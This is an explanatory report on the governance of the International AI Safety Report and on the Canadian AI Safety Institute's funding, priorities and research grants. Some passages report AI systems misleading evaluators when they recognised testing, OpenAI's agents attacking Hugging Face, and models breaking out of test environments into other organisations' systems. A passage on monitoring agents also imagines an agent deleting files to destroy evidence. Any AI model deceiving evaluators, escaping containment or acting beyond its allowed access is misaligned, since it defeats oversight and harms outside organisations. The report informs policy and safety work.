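The argument about uncertainty is stronger. Policymakers can find plenty of other work on privacy and copyright, but much less that weighs the evidence on AI systems escaping human control. To deal with the uncertainty, the 2026 edition draws on scenarios and forecasts by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. But where evidence is thin, the writers have to rely more on their own judgement, so a narrower scope makes the choice of writers matter more.

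The Report's work and the UN panel's overlap more than the planned division of labour suggested. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, after planning for the Report's 2026 edition had ended, and the panel's members took their seats only in February 2026, the month the Report came out. In September, the panel's first thematic brief used the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents to examine loss of control, a subject the Report had reserved for itself. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

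### Does the Report lean towards catastrophe?

Bengio's power over the Report's scope and writers gives people who think AI's dangers are exaggerated an obvious reason to distrust it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, has called fears that AI threatens humanity's existence "complete B.S." That is a criticism of the fears rather than of the Report, and someone could agree with him and still find the Report fair.

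Two of the people who objected to alarmist language in September 2026 did so alongside Bengio at a UN event in New York. Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive who sits on the UN panel, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, complained that people talk about AI risk as if either everyone will die or it hardly matters. Gulf News' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* shows that they were discussing statements by former employees of AI companies, not the Report. Bengio largely agreed with them, and stressed the difference between what scientists know and what they can only "plausibly extrapolate".

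The first Key Update suggests that he applies that standard, because it includes findings that a team trying to frighten ministers could have left out. It reported that some models had recognised when researchers were testing them and had misled the evaluators, but added that most of this evidence came from laboratories and might not carry over to real use. It also described research suggesting that "reasoning" models rely on sophisticated pattern-matching, and reported that AI had so far had little effect on overall employment and wages.

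The Report can be carefully worded and still favour some risks over others in its coverage. Loss of control took up 11 per cent of the pages on risks in 2025 and 16 per cent in 2026, even though its section shrank from ten pages to eight. Its share rose because six other topics were dropped. If those topics are left out of the 2025 total, the share fell from 20 per cent to 16.

The writing team changed in the same direction. Deborah Raji, known for her audits of bias in facial recognition, and Emma Strubell, who has studied the energy that AI models consume, wrote for the first edition but not the second. They may have left for unrelated reasons, but the second edition had less need of their expertise because it had no sections on bias or the environment. Readers who think present-day harms deserve more attention than future ones can fairly object to the 2026 edition, though more to its remit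 than to its accuracy. Bengio announced the narrower remit in his foreword.

In 2024, *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, praised how much the UK-led project had achieved in a short time but pointed to its narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short initial mandate. Claire Dennis, who co-led the paper, was later listed among the secretariat's UK staff. Since the paper came out, the pool of reviewers has grown, but the scope has become narrower. The mandate is no more secure, with no third edition announced.

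### A chair who campaigns

On 23 September 2026 Bengio addressed the UN Security Council. According to the text on his website (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*), he called for governments to license the most advanced AI systems, as they do medicines and nuclear energy, and to require liability insurance. He said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy. He accused a handful of companies and countries of "taking reckless risks with humanity's fate".

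These are policy recommendations, and the Report makes none. A government that opposes licensing could reasonably ask whether the person with the final say over the Report's wording can set aside his own conclusions. The speech was also more emphatic than some of the scientific work he helps to lead. He told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent", though he acknowledged that the future was uncertain. Two days earlier, the UN panel he co-chairs had published its brief on the Hugging Face attack, which did not predict a severe loss of control.

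Bengio's defence is that he keeps the roles apart, as he did in his launch interview with Transformer. His Security Council speech does not mention the Report. The 2024 rules require him to be neutral in the text but do not limit what he says elsewhere. It is unclear whether he was still chair in September, because the UK had extended his appointment only to deliver the edition that came out in February.

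A chair whose opinions are public also has an advantage. Any leading AI researcher has views on regulation, and readers who know Bengio's can check the Report for signs of their influence. But people who already distrust him may never read it, and a review meant to give governments a common starting point loses some of its value if its chair is a prominent participant in the debate.

His position at LawZero is a more serious problem than his speeches. He told the Council that the world needs technical solutions that make AI "safe by design", which is what LawZero is trying to build. The 2026 Report has a section on technical safeguards, a field in which his institute competes for attention and money. The contributors' page lists LawZero beside his name, but the simplest protection would be for him to leave the final decision on that section to someone else. The published account of the process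 does not mention such an arrangement.

### What government commissioning limits

The UK commissioned the Report, paid Mila to employ the writers and provides most of the secretariat. Ministers from the UK and India wrote forewords to the 2026 edition. With this many ties to the Report, the UK government might be able to discourage unwelcome findings without giving an order. The 2024 principles also make openness about the process "subject to any government confidentiality and security classification issues", which would let officials keep some of it private. There is no public evidence that they have used this exception.

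The best evidence that governments do not control the Report is that American officials commented on drafts and declined to support the final text, and the Report came out anyway. In the UN's climate panel, government delegations approve the summary for policymakers line by line, so a determined country can delay or dilute a sentence. This commits governments to the words they have approved. The Report does without that commitment so that its writers can work faster and more freely, and one result was that the US could decline to support it without affecting the text.

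That evidence concerns a government that neither paid for the Report nor appointed its chair. The UK did both, and it could decline to renew the funding or the appointment. A chair who hopes for a third contract has some reason not to embarrass the UK government. This is a smaller worry than it would be for a review of British AI policy, because most of the Report's unwelcome findings concern companies, not ministers.

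The ban on recommendations is a firmer limit, and it applies however independent the writers are. Bengio and colleagues report that most efforts to manage AI risks are voluntary and that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. They can't add that other countries should do the same. Even if the writers came to believe the evidence clearly favoured licensing, they could describe that evidence but not recommend licensing.

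Clare, the lead writer, sees value in that restraint. He told China Daily that policymakers should try to understand the situation better "regardless of where you stand on various policy questions". The 29 countries on the report's Panel, including China, disagree about much else in technology policy, and a report that argued for licensing would probably have had trouble keeping them all. But readers who want to know what the report's chair would do about the risks have to turn to his speeches.

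## The Canadian AI Safety Institute: its budget and how decisions are made

Canada funds new research, whereas the UK's contracts with Mila paid for a review of existing research. The federal government set aside C$50 million over five years in its April 2024 budget for what became CAISI. Of this, C$27 million (54 per cent) is for the academic programme of CIFAR, a charity that distributes the money.

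### Where the first C$50 million goes

Khan (2024), in *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, put that budget's AI package at C$2.4 billion. About 2 per cent of this was for CAISI and C$2 billion was for computing infrastructure.

CIFAR's C$27 million leaves C$23 million for everything else, presumably the CAISI office inside ISED and the projects at the National Research Council. There seems to be no public figure for how the two divide it. In a briefing note for ministers, federal officials counted 13 projects at the National Research Council, on subjects such as deepfake detection, safe robotic automation and the risks of autonomous AI agents.

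The ISED office probably spends most of its share on staff, who co-lead the international network's research on AI-generated content with Australia. They also hosted a meeting of the network in Vancouver and contributed tests in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to a joint multilingual evaluation of AI models. A university would be unlikely to do this work. The cost of this work is the hardest part of CAISI's budget to trace.

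The government has not published a running total of what CAISI has spent either, but spending on the academic programme can be roughly estimated. By the end of November 2025, CIFAR had announced ten one-year projects and two longer collaborations. The one-year projects received C$100,000 each and the collaborations up to C$700,000 each, according to Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. That makes about C$2.4 million. CAISI also gave C$1 million, through CIFAR, to the UK's Alignment Project. If that grant came out of the same C$27 million, then one year after the launch CIFAR had committed roughly C$3.4 million, or an eighth of its money.

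The estimate leaves out CIFAR's staff, its events and anything it awarded in 2026, so the true figure is higher. A slow start would be unsurprising anyway, because when ministers launched CAISI in November 2024 the programme had no directors and was still advertising for council members.

### Who sets the priorities

Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot direct the programme. Régis is a law professor at the Université de Montréal who specialises in health law and policy, and Papernot is a computer engineer at the University of Toronto. Both also hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs at national institutes, Régis at Mila and Papernot at Vector.

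A Research Council advises them. CIFAR named nine members on 3 February 2025, and Lowey reported that they came from the three national institutes, the National Research Council and the University of British Columbia. The members include Elissa Strome, who runs the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy at CIFAR. CIFAR had advertised three of the places to anyone active in Canadian AI, from any discipline or sector. Applicants had to send a CV and a statement of no more than 250 words. CIFAR describes the council's job as giving "advice and guidance". Members meet monthly over Zoom and receive a small annual honorarium.

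A group that meets for a few hours a month can comment on plans, but it can't run a funding programme. CIFAR was also due to open the first funding round on 30 January 2025, four days before it named the council. Members may have started work before the announcement, but Régis, Papernot and CIFAR's staff probably did most to shape that round.

It is less clear whether scientists or officials make the final decision on priorities, because CIFAR gave two different accounts on the day of the launch. Brooks wrote on CIFAR's website that CIFAR would steer the programme and that Bengio's Report would be the "initial roadmap" for choosing its subjects. In its press release, CIFAR (2024) said the programme would support "priorities identified by CAISI" while considering the Report. The first account puts the scientists in charge, while the second puts them under an institute led by a federal department.

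In practice the difference has probably been small. CAISI's priorities for 2025–26 were to assess the risks of AI systems, study how they work and interact with the real world, and develop ways to make them safer. Almost any AI safety proposal would fit one of these priorities, so researchers have chosen their own questions within broad limits set by officials. A future minister could set much narrower priorities and still call the programme investigator-led.

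Companies also have some influence. Each of the three national institutes has a team that deals with companies, and Régis said CAISI would choose questions relevant to what was happening in industry. She and Papernot said the results would generally be public and open source, which limits how far any one company could use the programme for its own ends.

### Who picks the projects

There appears to be no public account of who makes the final choice among applications, or of what happens when a council member's own institute applies. Such applications will come up in nearly every round, because Mila, Vector and Amii employ or support many of the Canadian researchers best placed to win these grants, and all three have people on the council. Two of them also supply the co-directors.

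CIFAR could hardly avoid this. Barring the three institutes from applying would exclude much of the country's expertise, and CIFAR would have few specialists left to ask if it kept their staff off the council. Funding bodies usually deal with the problem by sending proposals to outside reviewers and asking members to leave the discussion when a colleague applies. CIFAR may well do the same, but it has not published a policy for this programme.

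Leaving the room would solve only part of the problem. When the council discusses what the next call for proposals should cover, it has no applications to consider, so nobody has an obvious reason to leave. A member whose institute is strong in privacy research, for example, can argue in good faith for a call on privacy. CIFAR could make this easier to judge by publishing how many applications each institute submits and how many succeed.

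Bengio's position also connects the Report to Mila, which employed the Report's writers and whose researchers could then apply to a Canadian programme that the Report guided. The Report covers so many risks that it is hard to see how this could have given Mila an advantage. But one small group of people and institutions has helped define the problems and is well placed to receive money to work on them.

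### Known risks before existential ones

At the launch, Brooks wrote that the programme would address "both the short and long-term risk of AI systems". In his statement that day, Bengio called for "robust safety guarantees" for the most advanced models.

Three months later, Régis and Papernot described a narrower starting point in a CIFAR webinar. According to Lowey, the programme would focus at first on known and emerging risks, including deepfakes, misinformation, loss of privacy, bias and discrimination. It would not initially focus on the possibility that AI far more intelligent than humans could threaten humanity's survival, and it would not fund research on AI's environmental effects.

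These positions are compatible, because the co-directors were describing the programme's first months and still used the Report as a guide. Papernot had said in *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks* (Hemmadi, 2025) that the programme would try to answer some of the Report's questions. A programme of this size would have had to leave out most of them anyway.

But the co-directors left out a large part of the roadmap. The two longest sections on individual risks in the Report's January 2025 edition were those on the environment and loss of control. The section on loss of control is where the Report comes closest to existential risk, the subject the co-directors postponed. Loss of control is not the same as existential risk, though, and a project on how to supervise AI agents could have fitted the programme from the start.

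They said they excluded environmental research to make the best use of limited resources and keep the focus on safety. Lowey did not report a separate reason for postponing existential risk, but the pair's other comments suggest a few. Both argued that people will not adopt AI unless they think it is safe, and most people's doubts concern scams, fake content and their personal data. Régis also wanted research that would help policymakers. A C$100,000 project on detecting deepfakes might give a ministry something to use within a year, which is much harder to promise for a project on superintelligence.

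Computing power may have been another constraint. Papernot said the C$2 billion in the 2024 budget was "really just keeping us afloat", because it gave academics just enough computing to do their work. Some research on the most capable models needs far more computing, as well as access to the models that companies don't have to grant.

The strongest argument against the decision is that leaving out research on catastrophic risks does little to reduce its reliance on philanthropy. University researchers who work on privacy or bias rely on philanthropy much less because they can apply to ordinary public funders. Public money may do more good where philanthropists show less interest, but this argument would be stronger if near-term harms had no other public support. On balance, the decision is easy to defend for a first round of small grants but would be hard to defend for all five years.

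On 30 July 2025, less than six months after the webinar, the government announced that CAISI would contribute C$1 million to the Alignment Project. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Government of Canada partners with United Kingdom* (2025) describes the aim as keeping advanced systems transparent, predictable and responsive to human oversight, which is a long-term concern. Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board. CAISI had therefore begun to pay for the kind of research he had asked for at the launch, though by joining a British fund rather than opening its own call.

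### What the 2026 strategy adds

The government published a new national AI strategy, "AI for All", in June 2026. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada) promises C$50 million to expand CAISI's ability to track emerging risks, carry out technical research and conduct "transparent evaluations of AI models". The Prime Minister's Office (2026) also highlighted the evaluations in its announcement. The strategy makes evaluation a much larger part of CAISI's job than it was in 2024, when CIFAR mentioned it as one research subject among several.

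The money is probably new, although the sum is the same as in 2024. Ministers wrote that it would "expand" the institute, and officials had earlier called the first C$50 million an "initial investment". The government set no timetable for the promised money and did not divide it between CIFAR, the National Research Council and its own office.

| Announced | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
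| April 2024 | C$50 million | Five years | To set up and run CAISI, with C$27 million for CIFAR |
| June 2026 | C$50 million | Not given | To track risks, do technical research and evaluate models |
| December 2026 | C$2 million | Not given | Research on cyber defence |

The strategy began with C$2.7 billion, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), so CAISI's C$50 million was again about 2 per cent. BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* puts the funding for turning research into businesses at C$130 million. A programme to help artists and other creators use AI received the same amount as CAISI. The government has promised C$150 million as its share of the funding for LawZero, one professor's institute, which is three times what the strategy gave the national institute.

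Ministers present safety mainly as a way to get Canadians to use AI. They want the share of businesses that use it to rise from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034, and they note in the strategy that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. Because the government needs the public's trust for its economic plans, it has a lasting reason to pay for safety research, but also a reason to prefer findings that reassure people.

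Cohere, Canada's largest developer of AI models, could become a test of this. CAISI has signed a memorandum of understanding with the company on safety research and testing, and the government plans to invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere. If CAISI evaluates Cohere's models, a government body will be judging the products of a company the government partly owns. Publishing the results in full would be the best protection against bias, so a lot depends on how transparent CAISI is.

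### How the minister uses the institute

In February 2025 Lowey described an institute that would fund research and inform policy but have no regulatory authority. On 10 February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT the previous June because of worrying conversations but had not alerted the police. After the shooting, Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, gave the institute a more active role.

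Solomon met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and said he would ask CAISI to examine the company's model and advise his office, the radio station CKOM reported. On 10 April he announced that the institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols", according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). The Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records him telling senators four days later that CAISI would report back to him so that the government could decide what kind of regulation would work best.

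Later that month Solomon corrected himself, saying that the process was not finished and that the institute was still working out "exactly what they're going to get from OpenAI" (Narcity, *Ottawa to wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge*). CAISI has no legal power to demand documents, so it sees only what a company agrees to show it. Solomon's strongest way to press OpenAI was to threaten regulation, which is up to the minister and Parliament, not the institute.

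In June, Canada gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. Solomon had told the senators that CAISI was taking part in talks with the company, but he confirmed to BetaKit that access came through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the government's cyber defence agency (*Canadian government gains access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos model*). That makes sense for a tool that defenders want to use on their own systems. But unless CAISI has a separate arrangement, it would have to rely on another agency for access to one of the most important of the advanced models it is supposed to evaluate.

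When someone asked Solomon at a Montreal conference on 16 September whether AI poses an existential risk, he replied, "We take all the risks seriously," and pointed to CAISI and its C$50 million, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). However, CAISI's academic programme had chosen not to start with existential risk. The money for LawZero, which he announced the same day, would have been a better example.

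The federal budget of November 2026 apparently contained nothing new for CAISI. BetaKit's *What's in Budget 2026 for Canadian tech?* (2026) lists the budget's AI measures without mentioning it, though such a summary could miss a small item. It does list a plan to explore a Technology Stability Board, which would assess whether advanced models are safe and remain under human control. Ministers want the board to be international, modelled on the body that monitors the global financial system. Its work would overlap with the evaluations that the government assigned to CAISI five months earlier, and ministers have not explained how the two would fit together.

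On 3 December Solomon announced C$2 million for CAISI to research cyber defence, days after an attack on federal systems had affected at least 4,600 people and organisations. He said the money would help to explain AI-enabled attacks, detect threats earlier and make AI agents more secure (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). It is unclear whether CIFAR will handle any of it. The original plan gave cybersecurity to the National Research Council. Solomon also chose the subject himself in response to an attack, which is far from investigator-led research.

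### How CAISI compares with UK AISI

CAISI's first budget averages C$10 million a year. UK AISI's £66 million a year is about C$120 million at the exchange rate the Canadian government used in July 2025, or 12 times as much. If the strategy's C$50 million is new money and is also spread over five years, CAISI's average doubles and the ratio falls to six. The UK has about 1.7 times as many people as Canada, so population explains only a small part of the gap.

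The Alignment Project, a single British fund, has £27 million (about C$49 million), almost as much as CAISI's entire first budget. Outside partners, including Canada, provided some of the fund's money.

The two institutes differ less in the academic research they fund than their budgets suggest. UK AISI has a large technical staff, whereas CAISI, which has not published a headcount, relies on people who already work elsewhere. Universities pay the salaries of the professors who win CIFAR's grants, and some of these professors also hold publicly funded research chairs, so C$27 million pays for more research than it would if CAISI had to employ them.

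These figures probably understate the difference in the two institutes' ability to test models. CAISI's C$23 million for work inside the government comes to C$4.6 million a year, about a twenty-sixth of UK AISI's budget. The British figure also includes grants to outsiders, so the real gap is somewhat smaller. A minister who wants to know within weeks whether a company's safety systems work needs staff who can drop what they are doing, and a professor with a one-year grant to study something else can't give much help.

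Papernot has suggested that a small institute could cope by funding research that makes testing cheaper for everyone outside the companies. He gave the example of cryptography, which could shift the cost of testing and monitoring a system for a particular property from the regulator to the developer. This approach could suit Canada, which has strong researchers and little money for testing, but it will help only once the methods work on the largest models.

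In the meantime CAISI can get help from its larger partner, UK AISI. *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) describes the agreement renewed in October as combining Canada's strengths in research with British expertise in testing. The two governments will share sensitive information through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. They are also considering staff exchanges, from which Canada probably has more to gain, because UK AISI was already testing some leading models before their release while CAISI was still negotiating over what OpenAI would let it see.

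## What the Canadian research programme has paid for

Between June 2025 and March 2026 CIFAR announced 24 research projects under its CAISI programme, worth about C$4.4 million in total. Only two received more than C$165,000. Leading AI researchers won most of the early awards, while social scientists and humanities scholars led the projects in the latest round.

### The awards in order

*CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) lists ten one-year grants of C$100,000 each. Several deal with familiar problems, such as foreign interference in politics and AI models that memorise private information, while others look at how AI could go wrong in new settings. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, a chemist at the University of Toronto, is designing safeguards for laboratories in which AI runs the experiments, including a recorder modelled on an aircraft's black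 box.

In November 2025 CIFAR added two Solution Networks, teams drawn from several universities, and gave each C$700,000 over two years. One team is building a free tool to help courts detect fake evidence and legal documents containing material invented by a chatbot. Maura Grossman, who co-directs the team, warned that judges are "in a battle unarmed" (Wilbur, 2026, *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*). She wants the tool to indicate when its results are uncertain, and told Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*, that a tool that got 50 to 70 per cent of the way would still help the courts a great deal.

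The other network studies Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak. Language models trained on standard English often misclassify it as toxic, so an automated moderator may delete a harmless post. The team is writing the first safety and bias tests for Pidgin, with help from volunteers in Nigeria. Three of its six members work at Nigerian universities. The International Development Research Centre, a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries, shares the cost.

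Canada contributed C$1 million to the Alignment Project, a little over 3 per cent of the fund's C$29 million (£15.9 million) total when Canada joined in July 2025. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada listed the other backers as Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Three other computer scientists, Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, sit with Bengio on the project's advisory board.

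In February 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) named four Canadian projects that would each receive C$165,000 for a year, plus computing, with a possible second year. The first year costs C$660,000. Extending all four would bring the total to C$1.32 million, more than Canada has promised, so either some projects will stop after a year or other funders will have to help. The awards are small for this fund, which offered grants of up to C$1.8 million.

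CIFAR changed the terms for its next Catalyst round. It offered up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years and required the lead applicant to be an expert in the social sciences or humanities (CIFAR, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, 2025). It expected to fund at most six projects but funded eight, announced in March 2026 (Davidson, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, 2026). The eight projects share more than C$1 million, an average of at least C$125,000 each, close to the C$140,000 maximum.

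One of the eight will test whether chatbots become more persuasive as people get used to them. Most experiments on AI persuasion use a single conversation. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto will survey a representative sample of voters several times and compare those who keep talking to the same chatbot with those who talk to it once. They also want to separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of tailoring messages to the voter.

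The table lists the first-named researcher on each project, or both co-directors of a network. CIFAR did not publish most researchers' academic ranks, so the last column shows whether CIFAR described the lead as a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, which is a rougher sign of seniority. Chair holders are not always senior professors. Papernot held a chair as an assistant professor, according to Lowey.

| Announced | Lead | National institute | Subject | Amount | Chair |
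|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Matthew Taylor | Amii | Detecting foreign interference | C$100,000 | Yes |
| June 2025 | Ebrahim Bagheri | None | False information in the data behind search tools | C$100,000 | No |
| June 2025 | Yoshua Bengio | Mila | Explanations from language models | C$100,000 | Yes |
| June 2025 | Mijung Park | Amii | Privacy and explicit content | C$100,000 | Yes |
| June 2025 | Gillian Hadfield | Vector | Teaching AI agents to reason about norms | C$100,000 | Yes |
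| June 2025 | Gauthier Gidel | Mila | Automated attacks that expose weaknesses | C$100,000 | Yes |
| June 2025 | Alán Aspuru-Guzik | Vector | Automated chemistry laboratories | C$100,000 | Yes |
| June 2025 | Foutse Khomh | Mila | Safety checks for robots, coding tools and driverless cars | C$100,000 | Yes |
| June 2025 | Jackie Chi Kit Cheung | Mila | Human control of AI coding tools | C$100,000 | Yes |
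| June 2025 | Sheila McIlraith | Vector | Rules for AI agents | C$100,000 | Yes |
| November 2025 | Ebrahim Bagheri, Maura Grossman | Vector (Grossman) | AI-generated material in courts | C$700,000 | No |
| November 2025 | Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari, Blessing Ogbuokiri | Vector (Seyyed-Kalantari) | Bias against Nigerian Pidgin | C$700,000 | No |
| February 2026 | Zhijing Jin | Vector | Game theory for groups of AI agents | C$165,000 | Yes |
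| February 2026 | Linglong Kong | Amii | Correcting bad behaviour after release | C$165,000 | Yes |
| February 2026 | Yonatan Kahn | None | Physics data for testing how AI learns | C$165,000 | No |
| February 2026 | Bei Jiang | Amii | Measuring very rare failures | C$165,000 | Yes |
| March 2026 | Jean-François Godbout | Mila | Misinformation and AI literacy | Up to C$140,000 | No |
| March 2026 | Victoria Lemieux | None | Indigenous governance of AI | Up to C$140,000 | No |
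| March 2026 | Clemens Possnig | None | Democratic ways to align models | Up to C$140,000 | No |
| March 2026 | Semra Sevi | None | Chatbots and political attitudes | Up to C$140,000 | No |
| March 2026 | Matt Ratto | None | Social context in language models | Up to C$140,000 | No |
| March 2026 | Jesse Perla | None | Certifying AI for professional work | Up to C$140,000 | No |
| March 2026 | Michael Inzlicht | None | Simulated empathy in healthcare | Up to C$140,000 | No |
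| March 2026 | Seth Wynes | None | Safeguards against AI persuasion | Up to C$140,000 | No |

Kahn's entry is uncertain because Amii (2026) described both Toronto winners in the Alignment Project as chairs at the Vector Institute, but CIFAR described him only as a professor at the University of Toronto.

### How much of the C$27 million is accounted for

The announced grants are C$1 million for the 2025 Catalyst Grants, C$1.4 million for the Solution Networks, C$1 million for the Alignment Project and just over C$1 million for the 2026 Catalyst round. Together they make up about a sixth of the C$27 million that CIFAR received for the programme. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's grant record lists the agreement as running from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029, so almost a third of that time had passed by the March 2026 announcement.

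CIFAR has probably committed more than a sixth, because some of the money seems to reach the three national institutes without a public competition. Davidson (2026), in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, reported 2025 awards of C$2.4 million for 12 projects, exactly the total for the ten Catalyst Grants and the two networks. But she also credited the programme with Mila's AI Safety Studio and a Vector Institute study of 11 AI models, which are not among the 12 and have no published budgets.

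Amii has its own safety team, which worked with the programme in 2025. Lefaivre Škopac (2026), in *Amii Trust & Safety*, described a team of five, including two research scientists, an engineer and a postdoctoral fellow. As a rough illustration, if such a team costs C$750,000 a year and CIFAR paid for one at each of the three institutes, the total over four years would be C$9 million, a third of the budget. CIFAR could replace this illustration with actual figures by publishing what it gives each institute.

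If there are no such payments, the programme is well behind schedule. CIFAR would have about C$22.6 million left for the last three years, or C$7.5 million a year, more than twice what it had been awarding.

### What a C$100,000 grant buys

Each 2025 Catalyst Grant could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. If the grant had to cover the pay of both, it could spend at most C$50,000 on each, which would leave nothing for computing or travel. Hiring only one would leave some money for these.

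Computing is the tighter limit. In the 2026 round, CIFAR let applicants spend no more than 20 per cent of a project's costs on computing power, or C$14,000 a year for a project receiving the full C$70,000. This is enough to run experiments on small models or pay for access to a commercial one, but far too little to train a large one. Régis said in 2025 that the gap between private spending on AI and public spending on safety was "certainly a challenge" without easy solutions. These grants therefore suit questions that one or two people can answer with modest equipment, and many of the survey experiments in the 2026 round are a better fit than some of the technical projects in the 2025 round.

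### Bengio's project on hidden explanations

Bengio's Catalyst Grant funded research on making language models' explanations more trustworthy. A model can give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Bengio proposed to train AI to look for the hidden, or "latent", causes behind a statement and to judge how likely each one is.

He planned to use generative flow networks, a method he helped to develop. Such a network builds an object in small steps, such as a sentence one word at a time, and a separate rule scores each finished object. The network learns to produce an object x with probability P(x) = R(x)/Z, where R(x) is the object's score and Z is the sum of the scores of all possible objects. An explanation that scores twice as high therefore appears twice as often. There are too many possible explanations to add up all their scores, so the network has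 to learn the right proportions without doing so.

Suppose someone writes online that a medicine cured them. The medicine may have worked, they may have recovered anyway, or they may be selling it. If those explanations score 6, 3 and 1, a well-trained network will produce them 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, respectively. A system trained only to find the best explanation would give the first one every time, without showing that the others were plausible.

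Those smaller probabilities matter because Bengio ultimately wanted the project to produce a guardrail that monitors AI agents. If an agent asks to delete some files, the most likely reason may be harmless, but a cautious monitor should still stop the agent if there is a 10 per cent chance that it is destroying evidence. The score is the weak point, because if another language model assigns it, that model's mistakes will carry over into the probabilities and the monitor will be wrong with high confidence.

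The grant seems to have produced no published results, though its one-year term should have ended in 2026. Results may also be hard to attribute, because Bengio launched LawZero the day before CIFAR announced the grant, and BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* noted that LawZero is also working on guardrails for AI agents. Any progress could reasonably appear under LawZero's name, with the C$100,000 of federal money as a small contribution.

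### The Vector Institute's test of 11 models

The Vector Institute assessed the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading AI models. Accuracy is usually the share of test questions a model answers correctly, and reliability is whether it keeps doing so when someone repeats or rewords the question. Developers publish scores for their own models, so a comparison by a publicly supported institute gives a hospital or ministry a useful second source.

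Davidson called it a "landmark study" that would help ensure the models were safe for high-stakes use. She did not name the models or report any scores, so CIFAR's own account gives a potential buyer little useful information. Her claim is also too strong for this kind of test, because a model can answer questions accurately and still help a criminal. Any assessment of particular models dates quickly, since developers replace them within months.

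Bei Jiang's project for the Alignment Project addresses the deeper problem of rare failures. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about three in 1,000. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests. A model that passed those 1,000 tests and handled a million conversations a day could therefore still fail up to about 3,000 times daily. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

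Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, plans to use methods from fields that deal with rare events. If the methods work on language models, testers could estimate small risks without running millions of conversations.

### Mila's AI Safety Studio

Mila (2025) announced its AI Safety Studio on 10 October 2025, with a first project on chatbots and suicide prevention. It said the funding came from the "Canadian Institute for Safe AI", almost certainly a slip for CAISI, and did not give a sum. The studio's head, Simona Gandrabur, told BetaKit (*Mila researchers target “AI psychosis” amid concerns about chatbots’ mental health impact*) that she proposed the subject after joining Mila that summer.

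The studio builds filters that sit outside the chatbot. A chatbot's built-in safeguards tend to weaken over a long conversation, when a distressed user may be most at risk. University Affairs' *Mila aims to make chatbots safer* explains that an external filter checks the user's message before the chatbot receives it and the reply before the user sees it. If the filter detects a risk, it can block the exchange, reword it or direct the user to help. Mila trains the filters to recognise what someone means, including when they use indirect or metaphorical language that a list of forbidden words could miss.

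Mila planned to review the project after a year, measuring how often the filters correctly caught distress and how often they raised a false alarm. When distress is rare, even a filter with a low false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. If one conversation in 1,000 involves real distress, a filter that catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag 90 people in distress and about 1,000 who were not in every 100,000 conversations. Only about one alarm in 12 would be real. A developer might accept that if the filter only adds a helpline number, but not if it ends the conversation.

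Mila has since released a pilot version with ROOST, a non-profit that develops open-source safety tools. Mila describes it as a way to flag harmful replies about suicide, not a substitute for crisis support or human review. Mila does not appear to have published figures for either of the two measures, but the pilot is one of the few products of the programme that a company could already try.

### Guidance on containing AI agents

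In November 2026 CAISI published guidance on how to keep AI agents from causing harm beyond the tasks people give them. Researchers from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute developed it, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*. Organisations can adapt the playbook to their own level of risk, so a bank that lets an agent move money can take stricter precautions than a shop that uses one to answer emails. Of the 24 awards, McIlraith's grant on rules for AI agents is the closest in subject to the guidance.

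The timing was good. AI models from several companies had broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, and in October Papernot and Régis had joined Bengio, Hinton and Hadfield in signing an open letter that called for better containment. Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn* reported that the signatories wanted developers, in the short term, to cut off internet access for models capable of hacking. Businesses whose agents need the internet can't take that precaution, so they need advice on the options between no access and unrestricted access.

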